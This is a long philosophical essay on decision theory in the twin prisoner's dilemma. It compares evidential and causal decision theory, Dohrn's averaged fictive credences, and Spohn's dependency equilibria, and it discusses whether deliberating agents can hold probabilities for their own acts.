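In the twin game, whether the twin cooperates matters to the agent and is perfectly correlated with her act, but she does not cause it. EDT misrepresents whichever of her options differs from what the twin is actually doing. If he is cooperating, for example, EDT treats her defecting as a case in which he defects too. Dohrn discusses an equally strong correlation, between an act and a state that always causes it, and concludes that an agent who follows EDT relies on "perfect certainty in a falsehood" about one of her options.

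The agent's *p* of 1 and *q* of 0 therefore both become 0.5. Cooperating is now worth 500,000. Defecting is worth 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000, so she defects. Her exact twin does the same, and each receives 1,000.

She would also defect with any other common number, because defecting always adds a thousand. How closely the twin resembles her affects the values but not the advice, so evidence of their similarity, which determined her choice under EDT, no longer does.

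Dohrn's argument requires the agent to know that her twin acts the same way in both of the situations she compares. The corresponding assumption about Coco's health makes sense, since a man in the pre-migraine state might abstain for some unusual reason and still have his migraine. No such case is possible with an exact twin, because a twin who acted differently would not be exact. In a note, Dohrn grants that the causal link behind a correlation must hold across some range of possible situations, but he denies that the range has to include the option as EDT presents it. A causal theorist may accept this for the twin as well, but the evidential theorist he hopes to persuade has much less reason to, because the agent knows that her act and her exact twin's act match, whichever act it is.

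Another note concerns Newcomb's problem as a game between two people, in which the predictor is reliable only because he knows which option is dominant for the agent. Dohrn suspects that the agent can then tell which of her conditional probabilities is not misleading. If she and her twin both follow dominance, the one that is not misleading would be *q*. Using a probability of 0 for both options makes cooperating worth nothing and defecting worth 1,000, so the advice is the same.

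The choice of number does matter if a lone defector receives only 900,000. With the average of 0.5, cooperating is worth 500,000 and defecting 450,500, so both cooperate and receive a million each. A cautious agent who fears that her twin will defect may use 0 instead, and then both defect and receive a thousand each. Dohrn allows both numbers, so his theory does not settle which result a rational pair should reach.

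His procedure also has the same difficulty as CDT with the left-right game, which pays an agent only if she and her exact twin go different ways. Averaging gives going right a value of 10 and going left a value of 5. She refuses an offer to buy her winnings for 1, goes right, as does her twin, and receives nothing.

### What the probabilities add up to

Dohrn's table of Coco's credences keeps the unconditional probability of the pre-migraine state at 0.25 but sets both conditional probabilities at 0.55. No single probability function allows this. If *a* is the probability that Coco eats, the unconditional probability must be

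0.55*a* + 0.55(1 − *a*) = 0.55,

whatever *a* is. Coco's original numbers do fit together, but only if *a* is 1/14, because 0.9 × 1/14 + 0.2 × 13/14 = 0.25. That is a remarkably low probability of eating chocolate for a man who loves it.

Coco could restore coherence by raising the unconditional probability to 0.55 as well. But with an exact twin, if *p* and *q* are both 0.5, the probability that the two acts differ is 0.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) = 0.5. The agent would be deciding by a coherent distribution that gives the acts an even chance of differing, even though she is certain they will not.

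A better repair leaves the conditional probabilities at 0.9 and 0.2 and changes *a* to one half. The unconditional probability is then 0.55, and CDT gives exactly the values in Dohrn's tables, which are −54 and −55 for Coco and −51.5 and −5.5 for Paul. The default average and CDT also agree in the exact-twin case, where a causal agent with an *a* of one half values defecting at 501,000. The default average is therefore equivalent to CDT for an agent who considers all her options equally likely. But that equivalence gives Coco no reason to replace his 1/14 with one half, and Levi, like Spohn in 1977, would not let him use either number.

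Dohrn adds in a note that his constraint excludes weighting the conditional probabilities by the agent's option probabilities. The constraint allows this weighting if she adds the weighted figures together and uses the sum for every option. That sum is her unconditional probability, and the only objection to using it is the one based on the Button.

The procedure also needs both *p* and *q* to average, but the ratio formula defines only one of them for an agent who is certain of her act. Someone who accepts the no-probability thesis could still use the procedure without *a*, but only if she has conditional probabilities from another source.

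### How many options Paul has

An average gives each option equal weight, so it depends on how many options there are. Paul could refrain with his hands in his pockets, while whistling, or while looking out of the window. Suppose the probability that he is a psychopath is 0.9 if he presses and 0.1 if he refrains in any of these ways. With *n* ways to refrain, the average is (0.9 + 0.1*n*)/(*n* + 1).

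| Ways to refrain | Average | Value of pressing | Value of refraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | −45.00 | −5.00 |
| 5 | 0.233 | −10.33 | −2.33 |
| 11 | 0.167 | −1.67 | −1.67 |
| 12 | 0.162 | −1.00 | −1.62 |

With twelve or more ways to refrain, Dohrn's rule tells Paul to press. But nothing he cares about has changed, and neither has his evidence about himself. (With Dohrn's own figure of 0.2 for refraining, the average never falls to 1/6, so his example hides the problem.)

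One might reply that Paul should count options as one if they have the same outcomes and the same conditional probabilities. This solves the problem with whistling as long as whistling is completely uninformative. If whistlers are even slightly less likely to be psychopaths, the options differ again, and Paul must decide how small a difference has to be for him to ignore it.

Dohrn considers using every number between the lowest and highest conditional probabilities, which avoids the problem because extra ways to refrain do not change those limits. He rejects this because he thinks it gives Coco and Paul no definite advice, but by his own figures it does. Eating is better for Coco whichever common number he uses, and refraining is better for Paul at every number from 0.2 to 0.9. In the original twin game, defecting is better at every number from 0 to 1. The range gives Paul conflicting advice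 only when its lower limit is below 1/6. It also gives exact twins conflicting advice when a lone defector receives 900,000. An agent who used the range would sometimes get no recommendation, but describing her options more finely would not change the advice she gets.

Dohrn also rejects rules that avoid precise probabilities, such as maximin, which selects the option with the best worst-case outcome. These rules suit only some attitudes to risk, and they still need a minimum probability below which a danger may be ignored. Without that threshold, someone might not leave the house because a falling tile could kill her.

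### What counts as one decision

One reply to these objections is that fictive credences are not beliefs. Dohrn says that the agent adopts them "for deciding in S only", where S is the decision she faces, and keeps her real probabilities for forming beliefs and for other decisions. Coco still believes he has a 25 per cent chance of being in the state. The 0.55 is only a weight in a calculation, and the laws of probability do not constrain how such a weight relates to his beliefs. This answers the complaint that Coco's beliefs are incoherent, but the average still depends on the number of options.

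The reply also removes much of the reason for calling the rule evidential. EDT evaluates an act by what the agent should expect after performing it. Coco should expect a migraine with probability 0.9 after eating and 0.2 after abstaining, so the average, 0.55, is wrong in both cases. Dohrn admits that fictive credences depart from the evidence and can make the agent misjudge her options. But he criticises the unconditional probability for leaving out the evidence that an act provides, and the average doesn't match that evidence either.

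An agent who uses the numbers for only one decision also needs a way to tell where one decision ends and another begins. In Dohrn's example, listening to guitar music is also a sign of the pre-migraine state. If Coco decides about the chocolate first and eats it, he should raise his probability for the state to 0.9 before he decides about the music. If he makes both choices at once, he should find a probability for each combination and average those.

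This can change his decision about something that is no evidence of his condition. Suppose a pill would prevent the migraine but lower Coco's utility by 40. If someone offers him only the pill, it reduces his expected loss by 0.25 × 100 = 25, so he declines. If he must decide about the pill and the chocolate together, he has four combinations, with probabilities for the state of 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.55, so the pill now reduces his expected loss by 55. Eating the chocolate has a value of −39 with the pill and −54 without it, so he takes the pill. He does so only because he was offered it at the same time as the chocolate. A causal agent who keeps the probability at 0.25 declines the pill in both situations.

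## An outside observer's joint distribution over both choices

An onlooker's probabilities, unlike Dohrn's fictive credences, describe what she expects to happen. They are disinterested in the sense that she is not choosing between the options herself. Levi's and Spohn's arguments about deliberation therefore do not apply to her, and she can give a probability to each of the twin game's four possible outcomes.

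Suppose an onlooker has watched many similar pairs. She gives joint cooperation and joint defection a probability of 0.4 each, and gives 0.1 to each outcome in which only one player cooperates. Every number the agent might want can be calculated from these probabilities: *a* and *t* are 0.5, *p* is 0.8 and *q* is 0.2.

The agent cannot simply borrow this table. Suppose the onlooker announces it to both players, who follow EDT. With these values of *p* and *q*, both cooperate, although the onlooker gave each only an even chance of doing so. Her forecast was reasonable only for players who did not know it or did not follow EDT. Similarly, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus argue in *Dependency Equilibria* that public advice defeats itself if it gives a positive probability to an act that a player who believes the advice has reason to avoid. Game theorists call a distribution without this defect an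 equilibrium. Which distributions are equilibria depends on how a player values a departure from them.

### A mediator and a common prior

In a Nash equilibrium, the players' acts are probabilistically independent, and no player can do better by changing her own act while the others keep theirs. The only Nash equilibrium of the twin game is joint defection. Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, introduced in 1974, allows the acts to depend on each other. An imagined mediator draws a pair of acts from a joint distribution that both players know and tells each player only her own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if neither player ever has a reason to disobey.

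This can help both players. Suppose two drivers each get 6 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, she gets 2 and the other gets 7. Without a mediator, the best Nash equilibrium that treats them alike has each yield with probability 2/3, which is worth about 4.67 to each. Now suppose a mediator recommends yielding to both with probability 1/2, and to each driver alone with probability 1/4. A driver who hears "yield" assigns probability 2/3 to the other driver having heard it too. She has no reason to disobey, because yielding is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2, or about 4.67, and refusing is worth the same, 2/3 × 7. A driver who hears "don't yield" knows that the other will yield, and prefers 7 to 6. On average, each driver gets 5.25.

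The mediator's distribution is a common prior, a joint distribution that all the players share before any of them receives private information. Levi objected to it because it covers each player's own acts. But as Spohn and colleagues report, Aumann argued in 1987 that his model describes an outside observer's point of view. The player herself needs the prior only to infer from her own message what the other player has probably heard.

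In the twin game, a player who hears "cooperate" gives the twin's cooperating a probability of *p*. She keeps this probability when she considers disobeying, because her response cannot change the message the twin received. For her to obey, it would have to be true that

1,000,000*p* ≥ 1,001,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

The right side is always greater by 1,000, so the mediator can never recommend cooperating. Joint defection is therefore also the only correlated equilibrium.

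Exact twins who hear the same message either both obey or both disobey, so for them this comparison describes something that cannot happen. A causal theorist can accept this, since she compares the options while holding the twin's act fixed. But an onlooker who knew the players were exact copies would not expect one to disobey alone.

### Changing one probability

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, keeps Aumann's left side and changes the right. If the agent departs from cooperating, Spohn uses the probability that the twin cooperates given that she defects:

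1,000,000*p* ≥ 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*).

EDT uses this comparison, which holds when *p* − *q* is at least 0.001. A joint distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for both players, every act with positive probability passes this test against every alternative. Under Aumann's condition, a player who departs from the plan breaks the dependence, whereas under Spohn's she remains subject to it whatever she does.

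When the distribution gives both of the agent's options a positive probability, each must be at least as good as the other, so they must tie. In the twin game, *p* − *q* must then be exactly 0.001. If the two players also have the same probability of cooperating, *q* is 0.999*a* and *p* is 0.001 more, which gives one equilibrium for each value of *a*:

| *a* | *p* | *q* | Value of either option |
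|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1009 | 0.0999 | 100,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.4995 | 500,500 |
| 0.9 | 0.9001 | 0.8991 | 900,100 |

In these equilibria the two acts are nearly independent, so nobody who knows that the players are close copies could believe any of them. The dependence can be stronger in other games. In Spohn's own prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The options tie in that game when *p* − *q* is one half.

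In other equilibria, the players do unequally well. An observer could be 90 per cent confident that the agent will cooperate and 90 per cent confident that the twin will defect. If the observer also assigns a probability of 0.09009 to both cooperating, each option is worth 100,100 to the agent and 900,900 to the twin, so neither player can improve her conditional expected value by switching.

Spohn looked for such a concept because he thought cooperation should be a rational possibility even when players know how many times they will play the prisoner's dilemma. The usual argument against this starts with the last round, where defecting is better whatever the other player does, and works back to the first. Spohn accepts that the argument is valid under suitable assumptions, but regards its conclusion as "an outright refutation of the underlying theory of rationality". He therefore reconsidered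 the single game on which the argument depends.

### Certain cooperation as a limit

The equilibrium Spohn most wants is the one in which both players certainly cooperate. But *q* is then undefined, so his test cannot compare cooperating with defecting. His official definition avoids this with a sequence of distributions. A joint distribution *P* is a dependency equilibrium if there is a sequence *P*₁, *P*₂, … such that

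1. each distribution in the sequence gives every pair of acts a positive probability;
2. the sequence tends to *P*;
3. for each player, and for every option that has a positive probability in *P*, the limit of its conditional expected value is at least as high as the limit for any alternative.

Spohn would rather take conditional probabilities as basic, but he expected game theorists to find limits more familiar. He explains this preference in his longer 2003 paper, *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations*.

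Two sequences illustrate the definition. In both, each player defects with a small probability ε that shrinks to zero. The players' acts always match in one sequence and are independent in the other.

| | Matched acts | Independent acts |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 1 − ε | (1 − ε)² |
| **Only the agent cooperates** | 0 | ε(1 − ε) |
| **Only the twin cooperates** | 0 | ε(1 − ε) |
| **Both defect** | ε | ε² |
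| ***p*** | 1 | 1 − ε |
| ***q*** | 0 | 1 − ε |
| **Value of cooperating** | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000(1 − ε) |
| **Value of defecting** | 1,000 | 1,000,000(1 − ε) + 1,000 |

(The zeros in the matched column break the first clause of the definition. One can repair this by giving each mismatch a probability of ε² and reducing the matching cells accordingly. Then *q* is ε, which still tends to zero.)

Both sequences end in the same distribution, where joint cooperation has a probability of 1. Cooperating is better by 999,000 throughout the sequence with matched acts, while defecting is better by 1,000 throughout the one with independent acts. In other sequences with the same end, *q* can tend to any number from 0 to 1, and cooperating passes the test whenever that number is at most 0.999. Whether the agent should cooperate therefore depends on the sequence, because the final distribution does not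 contain a value for *q*.

Spohn's definition requires only that some suitable sequence lead to an equilibrium, and different equilibria can have different sequences. Joint cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but so is joint defection, because the agent's acts may be independent of the twin's in the sequence that leads to it. The equilibria depend only on the payoffs, so they are the same for exact copies as for two strangers with nothing in common.

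Spohn proves more generally that any pair of acts at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is itself a dependency equilibrium. He constructs the sequence by giving almost all the probability to the better pair and the small remainder to the Nash equilibrium. In the twin game, the remainder goes to joint defection, and the result is the matched column of the table. Spohn and colleagues extend the theorem to any number of players and allow any dependency equilibrium to take the place of the Nash equilibrium. They conclude that individually rational players can always reach an outcome that can't be improved for one player without making another worse off. But the proof only supplies a belief on which a defector meets a defector, and gives the players no reason to hold that belief.

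An exact twin does supply a reason. If the onlooker may use only sequences in which the acts match, apart from vanishing exceptions, joint cooperation passes the test. Joint defection fails, because in a matched sequence that leads to it *p* is 1, so cooperating is worth 1,000,000 and defecting only 1,000. This result follows from what Lawrence Davis in 1977 called the mirror principle, that people in the same decision situation act in the same way. Spohn agrees with the conclusion but finds the argument too quick, since joint defection also satisfies the mirror principle, and he wants a theory of rationality from which cooperation follows. But his own definition also allows joint defection. To make cooperation necessary, he and his later co-authors need an additional rule that players should choose an equilibrium that can't be improved on for everyone, which exact twins who follow EDT don't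 need.

The left-right game, which pays an agent only if she and her exact twin go different ways, also favours Spohn's condition as a description of exact twins. Every distribution on which they always match is a dependency equilibrium, because both options then have a conditional value of zero. None is a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to go left would expect 20 from going right alone. An onlooker who knows that the twins are exact therefore cannot accept any correlated equilibrium of this game, since each gives some probability to a mismatch. These dependency equilibria at least correctly imply that both players will receive nothing.

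### The shape of the set of equilibria

Spohn called the calculation of dependency equilibria "a messy business" because it involves quadratic equations even for two players. Mathematicians have since studied these equations systematically, and Portakal and Sturmfels named the set of solutions the Spohn variety in *Geometry of Dependency Equilibria* (2022). When each player has two options, a joint distribution has four probabilities that must add up to 1, so three are free. Each player's tie gives one equation, and the two equations normally leave a curve of solutions. *The GameTheory package for Macaulay2* (2025), which presents software for computing the equations, explains that this curve is elliptic for a typical game of this size.

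The prisoner's dilemma is a special case in which the curve splits into two pieces. Portakal and Windisch (2024), in another paper called *Dependency Equilibria*, describe both pieces for a version with jail terms. One piece runs from certain joint cooperation to certain joint defection, and the two ways of mismatching are equally probable everywhere on it. The equilibria in the table for the twin game form such a piece. The unequal equilibria lie on the other piece.

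Portakal and Windisch also find a simple test for whether equilibria that give every pair of acts a positive probability can come arbitrarily close to joint cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, they can if each player prefers joint cooperation to joint defection but would do even better by defecting alone. The twin game meets this condition, but the version in which a lone defector receives only 900,000 does not. In that version, when joint cooperation is almost certain, the options would tie only if *q* were 999,000/899,000, or about 1.11, which is too high for a probability.

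Joint cooperation is still a dependency equilibrium of that version under Spohn's definition, which does not require a tie with an option whose probability is zero in the limit. Portakal and Windisch require the limits to be equal even then. This simplifies the algebra, but with ordinary probabilities it excludes the two obvious equilibria of a game in which a couple want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. Portakal and Windisch therefore also allow sequences whose members are not genuine probabilities and may even be complex numbers.

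On their wider definition, the prisoner's dilemma has an equilibrium in which the agent cooperates and the twin defects. In the twin game, the agent then receives nothing. For defecting to be worth nothing too, *q* would have to be −0.001. Spohn's definition rules out this equilibrium, because a player in a dependency equilibrium can't expect less than she can guarantee herself, which here is 1,000. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) compares the two definitions and shows that Spohn's keeps every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with two options each. Spohn's version is clearly better for advice on what to do.

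*Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) studies equilibria in which a graph specifies which players' acts may depend on each other. A graph that allows no dependence gives Nash equilibria, and one that allows dependence among all players gives dependency equilibria. Intermediate graphs, which require at least three players, would suit a group in which an agent has one close copy among several strangers.

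### Where the dependence comes from

Spohn first thought of dependency equilibria in 1982 but put the idea aside for about twenty years because it seemed to make no causal sense. If the twin moved after seeing the agent's act, his act could depend on hers, but if her act also depended on his, there would be a causal loop. Spohn later decided that the players need not believe in a loop. According to Hans Reichenbach's principle of the common cause, two correlated events that do not influence each other have a common cause, and the two players' choices could have one.

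To show how, Spohn proposes "reflexive decision theory." An ordinary decision model contains the agent's options, the possible states of the world, and her probabilities and utilities. Together these represent her decision situation, the state of mind from which she acts. A reflexive model adds the situation itself as a variable that causes her act and has causes of its own. Spohn credits Eells with introducing such models in 1982.

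The agent can then consider effects of her decision situation other than the act. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire offers someone a million dollars for intending tonight to drink an unpleasant but harmless toxin tomorrow. The reward depends only on the intention. Spohn argues that his theory can make it rational to drink the toxin and, from a causal point of view, to take one box in Newcomb's problem. He had previously defended taking both boxes, starting in 1978.

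In the twin game, the common cause is whatever made the players' decision situations alike. In the original story, over a long career together, each of the two criminals has come to expect the other to reason as she does. Spohn holds that they are free to break this entanglement, which leads them to defect, or to maintain it, which lets them justify cooperating.

This freedom creates a difficulty for Spohn. If the agent can break the entanglement alone, she gains a thousand dollars while the twin goes on cooperating, and a causal theorist will ask why she should not. Spohn expects his theory to explain commitment, drawing on Edward McClennen's account of resolute agents, who carry out a plan they had good reason to adopt. But the players here make no agreement, and any effect of their shared history on the twin's state of mind has already occurred. If the agent can break the entanglement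 only together with her twin, as when they are exact copies, breaking it costs each of them $999,000. That is a strong reason to maintain it, but it depends on the copy being exact and would be just as strong without a reflexive model.

### Whose probabilities they are

A dependency equilibrium includes a probability for each player's act, which seems to conflict with Spohn's 1977 argument that deliberators have no probabilities for their own acts. Spohn avoids the conflict by reading the probability of an act as what other people believe about the player, which he considers the only meaningful interpretation for dependency equilibria. So *a* is the twin's or an onlooker's probability, and *t* is the agent's.

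The agent still needs *p* and *q*, but Spohn always allowed probabilities conditional on an act. His test compares only conditional expected values, in which *a* doesn't appear. The value of *a* determines which options must pass the test, and someone else's opinion can supply it. This is a neat solution, as long as the agent and the onlooker have the same *p* and *q*.

An outside observer's probabilities may not be the right ones for the agent. With the record that mixes a trusting town and a suspicious one, an observer who doesn't know which town a pair comes from should set *p* well above *q*, but an agent who knows should set them equal. If she used the observer's probabilities, she would cooperate because of a correlation that knowing the town already accounts for.

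The onlooker should therefore know at least as much about the players' background as the agent does. Her disinterested distribution is useful to the agent only if she knows what makes the players alike but not what they will do. If the players are deterministic and she has worked out that they will cooperate, she gives joint cooperation a probability of 1. The denominator of *q* is then zero, so *q* is undefined for her, just as it is for a well-informed agent. The arguments about deliberation don't apply to her because she is disinterested, but that alone doesn't prevent this problem.

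### Players who hold the joint distribution themselves

Spohn and colleagues go further than Spohn did in 2007. In their account of "entangled belief systems", a player has probabilities for her own options (*a*), which they call her indecision state, and probabilities for the other players' acts given each of her own (*p* and *q*). Together these give a full joint distribution, so the account abandons the no-probability thesis, at least for the purposes of the model.

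One objection to believing that the players' acts are correlated comes from causal models, which often treat a choice as an intervention that cuts the act off from whatever would otherwise have caused it. If each player regards both acts this way, the acts can have no common cause and should be independent. Spohn and his co-authors reply that decision theory itself treats a choice as the result of the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the players' beliefs and desires have plenty of time to influence each other before the players choose.

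They also describe a model in which nature, history or society produces a joint distribution over the players' states of mind, and rules of rationality assign an act to each state. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player would have a higher expected payoff in a state of mind other than those it gives her. A cooperator can then be content with her state because people who share it tend to meet other cooperators.

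But a player can be content with her state of mind without having a reason to act on it. The tickle defence seems to apply again, with the state of mind in place of the craving, so a player who knows her state should set *p* and *q* equal and defect. Spohn and his co-authors answer that she is aware of her state without getting information from it as she would from a weather report, and that the state already implies her choice. The second point is more convincing than the first, because her act remains evidence about her twin until she has worked out what her state implies, as with shared motives. But she should still take account of what she knows about her state, whatever we call her awareness of it.

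Their formal justification for the equilibrium is a theorem about what the players know. If each player knows that the others share her joint distribution and use it to maximise conditional expected value, then the distribution can give positive probability only to acts that maximise conditional expected value, which makes it a dependency equilibrium. They admit that the theorem is trivial, as is the corresponding theorem for Nash equilibria. It shows that the concept is consistent, but a causal theorist will reject the assumption that rational players maximise conditional expected value.

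Spohn and his co-authors also adapt Skyrms's model of deliberation. They show that several ways of revising a joint distribution can settle only at a dependency equilibrium. Rules that revise each player's probabilities separately may gradually weaken the correlation between them, so they propose a rule that moves probability towards the pair made up of each player's best act. A player could follow this rule by keeping a record of joint play, real or imagined.

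This rule can create a correlation. Suppose the two players in the twin game start out acting independently, each with an even chance of either act, and at every step they move the joint distribution halfway towards the pair of acts that is currently best.

| Step | Both cooperate | Each mismatch | Both defect | *p* | *q* | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Defect |
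| 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.17 | Cooperate |
| 2 | 0.563 | 0.063 | 0.313 | 0.90 | 0.17 | Cooperate |
| 3 | 0.781 | 0.031 | 0.156 | 0.96 | 0.17 | Cooperate |

At first defecting is better by 1,000, so both players move towards joint defection. This makes one pair of matching acts more probable, which lowers *q* to one sixth and leaves *p* at one half. Cooperating now looks far better, and the players move towards cooperating with certainty, with *q* still at one sixth. They have learnt nothing about how alike they are. The correlation comes from mixing their original opinion with a later one, much as it came from mixing the two towns in a single record. A process like this provides one of Spohn's sequences, but an agent should trust the resulting *q* only if she has independent evidence for it.

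### Rates of change in place of a table

A forum post, *Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, represents dependence differently. Each player chooses a probability of cooperating and believes that raising it by a small amount ε would raise her twin's by *k*ε. An entangled equilibrium is a pair of probabilities at which neither player expects to gain by slightly changing her own.

In the twin game, such a change brings her 1,000,000*k*ε because the twin becomes more willing to cooperate, and costs her 1,000ε. She gains by becoming more cooperative if *k* is greater than 0.001, which is also the threshold for *p* − *q* under EDT. If *k* is always above the threshold for both players, the only entangled equilibrium is for both to cooperate with certainty. In a prisoner's dilemma with Spohn's payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the threshold is one half.

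The players may also disagree about the rate. In the post's other example, which uses Spohn's payoffs, one player sets *k* at 1 minus the square of the difference between their probabilities of cooperating, and the other sets it at 1 minus the difference. Both players think that when these probabilities are close, a small change in their own would have a large effect on the other player. There are then three equilibria. In one, both players cooperate for certain. In another, the first cooperates for certain and the second with probability one half, which is worth 1 to the first and 2.5 to the second. In the third, the first cooperates with probability 0.71 and the second defects.

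An advantage of this approach is that an agent who is certain to cooperate can still ask what would happen if she became slightly less likely to cooperate. She doesn't have to divide by the probability of defecting, so *k* need not disappear when *a* reaches 1. But the post stipulates *k* without explaining how she would arrive at it. It also only sketches a proof that an equilibrium always exists, and warns that the claim might be false.

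Economists once applied a similar idea, called conjectural variation, to two competing firms. Each firm decided how much to produce by guessing how the other's output would vary with its own. Critics objected that when firms decide simultaneously, neither can respond to the other, and economists came to treat the theory as a rough description of firms that compete repeatedly. Spohn notes the resemblance to his own proposal and hopes that a common cause can answer the objection. This answer works better for exact twins than for firms. If someone had given both twins slightly different reasons, they would have changed their minds together, so a rate of 1 describes how the shared process responds to a change in its inputs. The agent's difficulty is that her inputs are already given, and she must decide what output the process produces from them.

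## Whether the twin's act can have a probability when the agent's has none

In Spohn's reading of dependency equilibria, other people have *a*, while the agent has *t*, *p* and *q*. But these three numbers are usually enough to calculate the fourth. By the law of total probability,

*t* = *pa* + *q*(1 − *a*),

and so, whenever *p* and *q* differ,

*a* = (*t* − *q*)/(*p* − *q*).

If *p* is 0.9, *q* is 0.2 and *t* is 0.55, then *a* is 0.35/0.7 = 0.5. Even if the agent has never considered how likely she is to cooperate, her other opinions are coherent only if that probability is one half. If she has no *a*, she must also lack a precise value for at least one of *p*, *q* and *t*. With an exact twin, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so *a* equals *t*, and she can't have a probability for his act without having one for her own.

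Spohn derived this formula himself in 1977, and it is his reason for extending his ban on option probabilities to events that depend on the act. In his sense, an event depends on an act if its probability differs according to whether the agent performs the act. The twin's choice therefore counts, although the agent has no influence on it. Under Spohn's 1977 principle, then, the agent cannot have the *t* that his later reading gives her.

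How much the agent can think about her twin's act without a probability for her own depends on how closely he resembles her. Suppose she thinks he has a 0.501 probability of taking an option if she takes it, and 0.499 if she doesn't. If her overall probability that he takes it is 0.5, her probability of taking it herself must be 0.5, but if the first is 0.5005, the second must be 0.75. Hardly anyone has such exact opinions about another person, so in practice she can have a good idea of how likely this twin is to take the option without any idea of how likely she is to take it herself. With an exact twin, even a rough opinion about his act is also an opinion about her own.

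### Which decision rules need *t*

EDT needs only *p* and *q*. If *p* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2, cooperating is worth 900,000 and defecting is worth 201,000, so the agent cooperates. She can also evaluate a side bet without *t*. Suppose that when she chooses, she can pay 500 for a ticket that pays 1,000 if the twin cooperates, and that buying it is no evidence about the twin. Given that she cooperates, the ticket is worth 900, so she buys it.

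Spohn points out that if we remove option probabilities from Jeffrey's theory, we can no longer give an expected utility to a proposition that says only that the agent will take one of several options. For example, the expected utility of "I will cooperate or defect" would be 900,000*a* + 201,000(1 − *a*), which we can't calculate without *a*. But this doesn't affect her choice, because the proposition is true whatever she does.

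CDT needs *t* unless one option is better whatever the twin does, as defecting is with the original payoffs. Even with those payoffs, a causal agent needs *t* to decide about the ticket, which is worth 550 if *t* is 0.55 and 200 if *t* is 0.2. She also needs at least a rough value for *t* in the game where a lone defector receives 900,000.

For this reason, Levi thinks his thesis undermines CDT as well as Jeffrey's theory, at least where the two conflict. He keeps only theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option. Joyce replies in *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) that nothing in CDT forces agents to predict their own acts. Joyce is right about the causal formula, which contains *t* but not *a*. But Levi's objection applies to an agent who also has different values for *p* and *q*, as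 anyone with a similar twin normally would.

### Gaps in other opinions

The same formula applies to anything correlated with the agent's act. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Under the no-probability thesis, he can't have a probability for her worrying. He also imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, when he believes he will make the same choice next Tuesday. Levi allows an agent to have probabilities for her future choices, but here a probability for next week's choice would also be a probability for tonight's.

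The gaps can also affect opinions about the present. Coco's original numbers implied a probability of 1/14 that he will eat the chocolate. Suppose one of them, his overall probability of 0.25 for the pre-migraine state, comes from a blood test. To avoid having a probability for eating, Coco must give up the test result or one of his conditional probabilities while he decides. Similarly, if a well-informed onlooker tells the agent that her twin has a 55 per cent chance of cooperating, she can't both accept this estimate and keep her *p* and *q*. Hájek notes that this conflicts with a general principle that people should adopt the probabilities of anyone they regard as an expert.

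Liu and Price could answer that the gap lasts only as long as the deliberation, just as Miss Marple's lasts only while she works out what a clue means. This comparison is much less convincing for Coco's blood test, because he has already worked out what the test means and has learnt nothing since that casts doubt on it.

The gaps also make it harder to learn from later evidence. Under the usual rule for learning, conditionalisation, an agent who learns *E* changes her probability for each proposition to her old probability for it given *E*. Hájek points out that if we define this conditional probability by the ratio formula, the rule requires *E* to have had a probability beforehand. So if *t* is undefined, an agent who learns that her twin has cooperated can't use the rule to revise any of her opinions.

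### What an agent's preferences can show

These gaps matter for an argument that a rational person's degrees of belief must obey the laws of probability. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if someone's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, we can represent her as maximising expected utility with a single probability function. Philosophers argue from such representation theorems that a rational person really has these probabilities.

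Savage's function assigns probabilities only to states of the world and combinations of states. Each state is compatible with every act, so no combination of states amounts to the agent's performing a particular act or getting an outcome that depends partly on what she does, such as winning a million dollars. Her preferences could therefore satisfy all of Savage's axioms even if her opinions about her own acts and winnings were incoherent.

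Someone who accepts the no-probability thesis could reply that no probability is missing, because a deliberating agent has none for her acts and therefore none for outcomes that depend on them. But the inference from acts to outcomes uses the law of total probability, which holds only for degrees of belief that already obey the laws of probability. An argument meant to show that rational degrees of belief obey those laws can't assume that they do. It would also be strange to defend one central Bayesian principle by giving up another, and the reply conflicts with conditionalisation, which doesn't allow probabilities to disappear merely because the agent has started to deliberate.

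Fishburn's model, which Spohn prefers, gives the agent *p* and *q* without *a*, but Spohn considers it hopeless to derive a separate set of probabilities for each option from her preferences alone. Balch and Fishburn proved a representation theorem for the model, but only by adding objective probabilities. Spohn doesn't think this makes *p* and *q* meaningless, since theoretical concepts need not be definable in observable terms. But the same reasoning weakens his complaint that nobody could work out *a* from an agent's choices and preferences. He must rely on his claim that *a* plays no role in her decisions, which a causal theorist need not accept.

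### Taking conditional probabilities as basic

If we don't define conditional probabilities as ratios, the agent can have *p* and *q* without *a* or *t*. EDT then gives her the same recommendations as before. She can also learn from her decision. When she decides to cooperate, she conditionalises on cooperating, and her probability that the twin cooperates becomes *p*, or 0.9.

Learning from the twin's act is still a problem. Suppose the two players had the same teacher, who may have taught that one should cooperate. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the teacher did. She would raise this probability to 0.8 if she learnt that the twin had cooperated, and lower it to 0.2 if she learnt that he had defected. By the law of total probability,

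0.5 = 0.8*t* + 0.2(1 − *t*),

so *t* is 0.5, and *a* is (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7, or about 0.43. To avoid this result, she must give up her opinion about the teacher or about how the twin's act would change it. Hájek's objection about learning therefore applies even if conditional probabilities are basic. Rabinowicz requires only that an agent's incomplete set of probabilities could be completed coherently, but here there is just one way to complete it.

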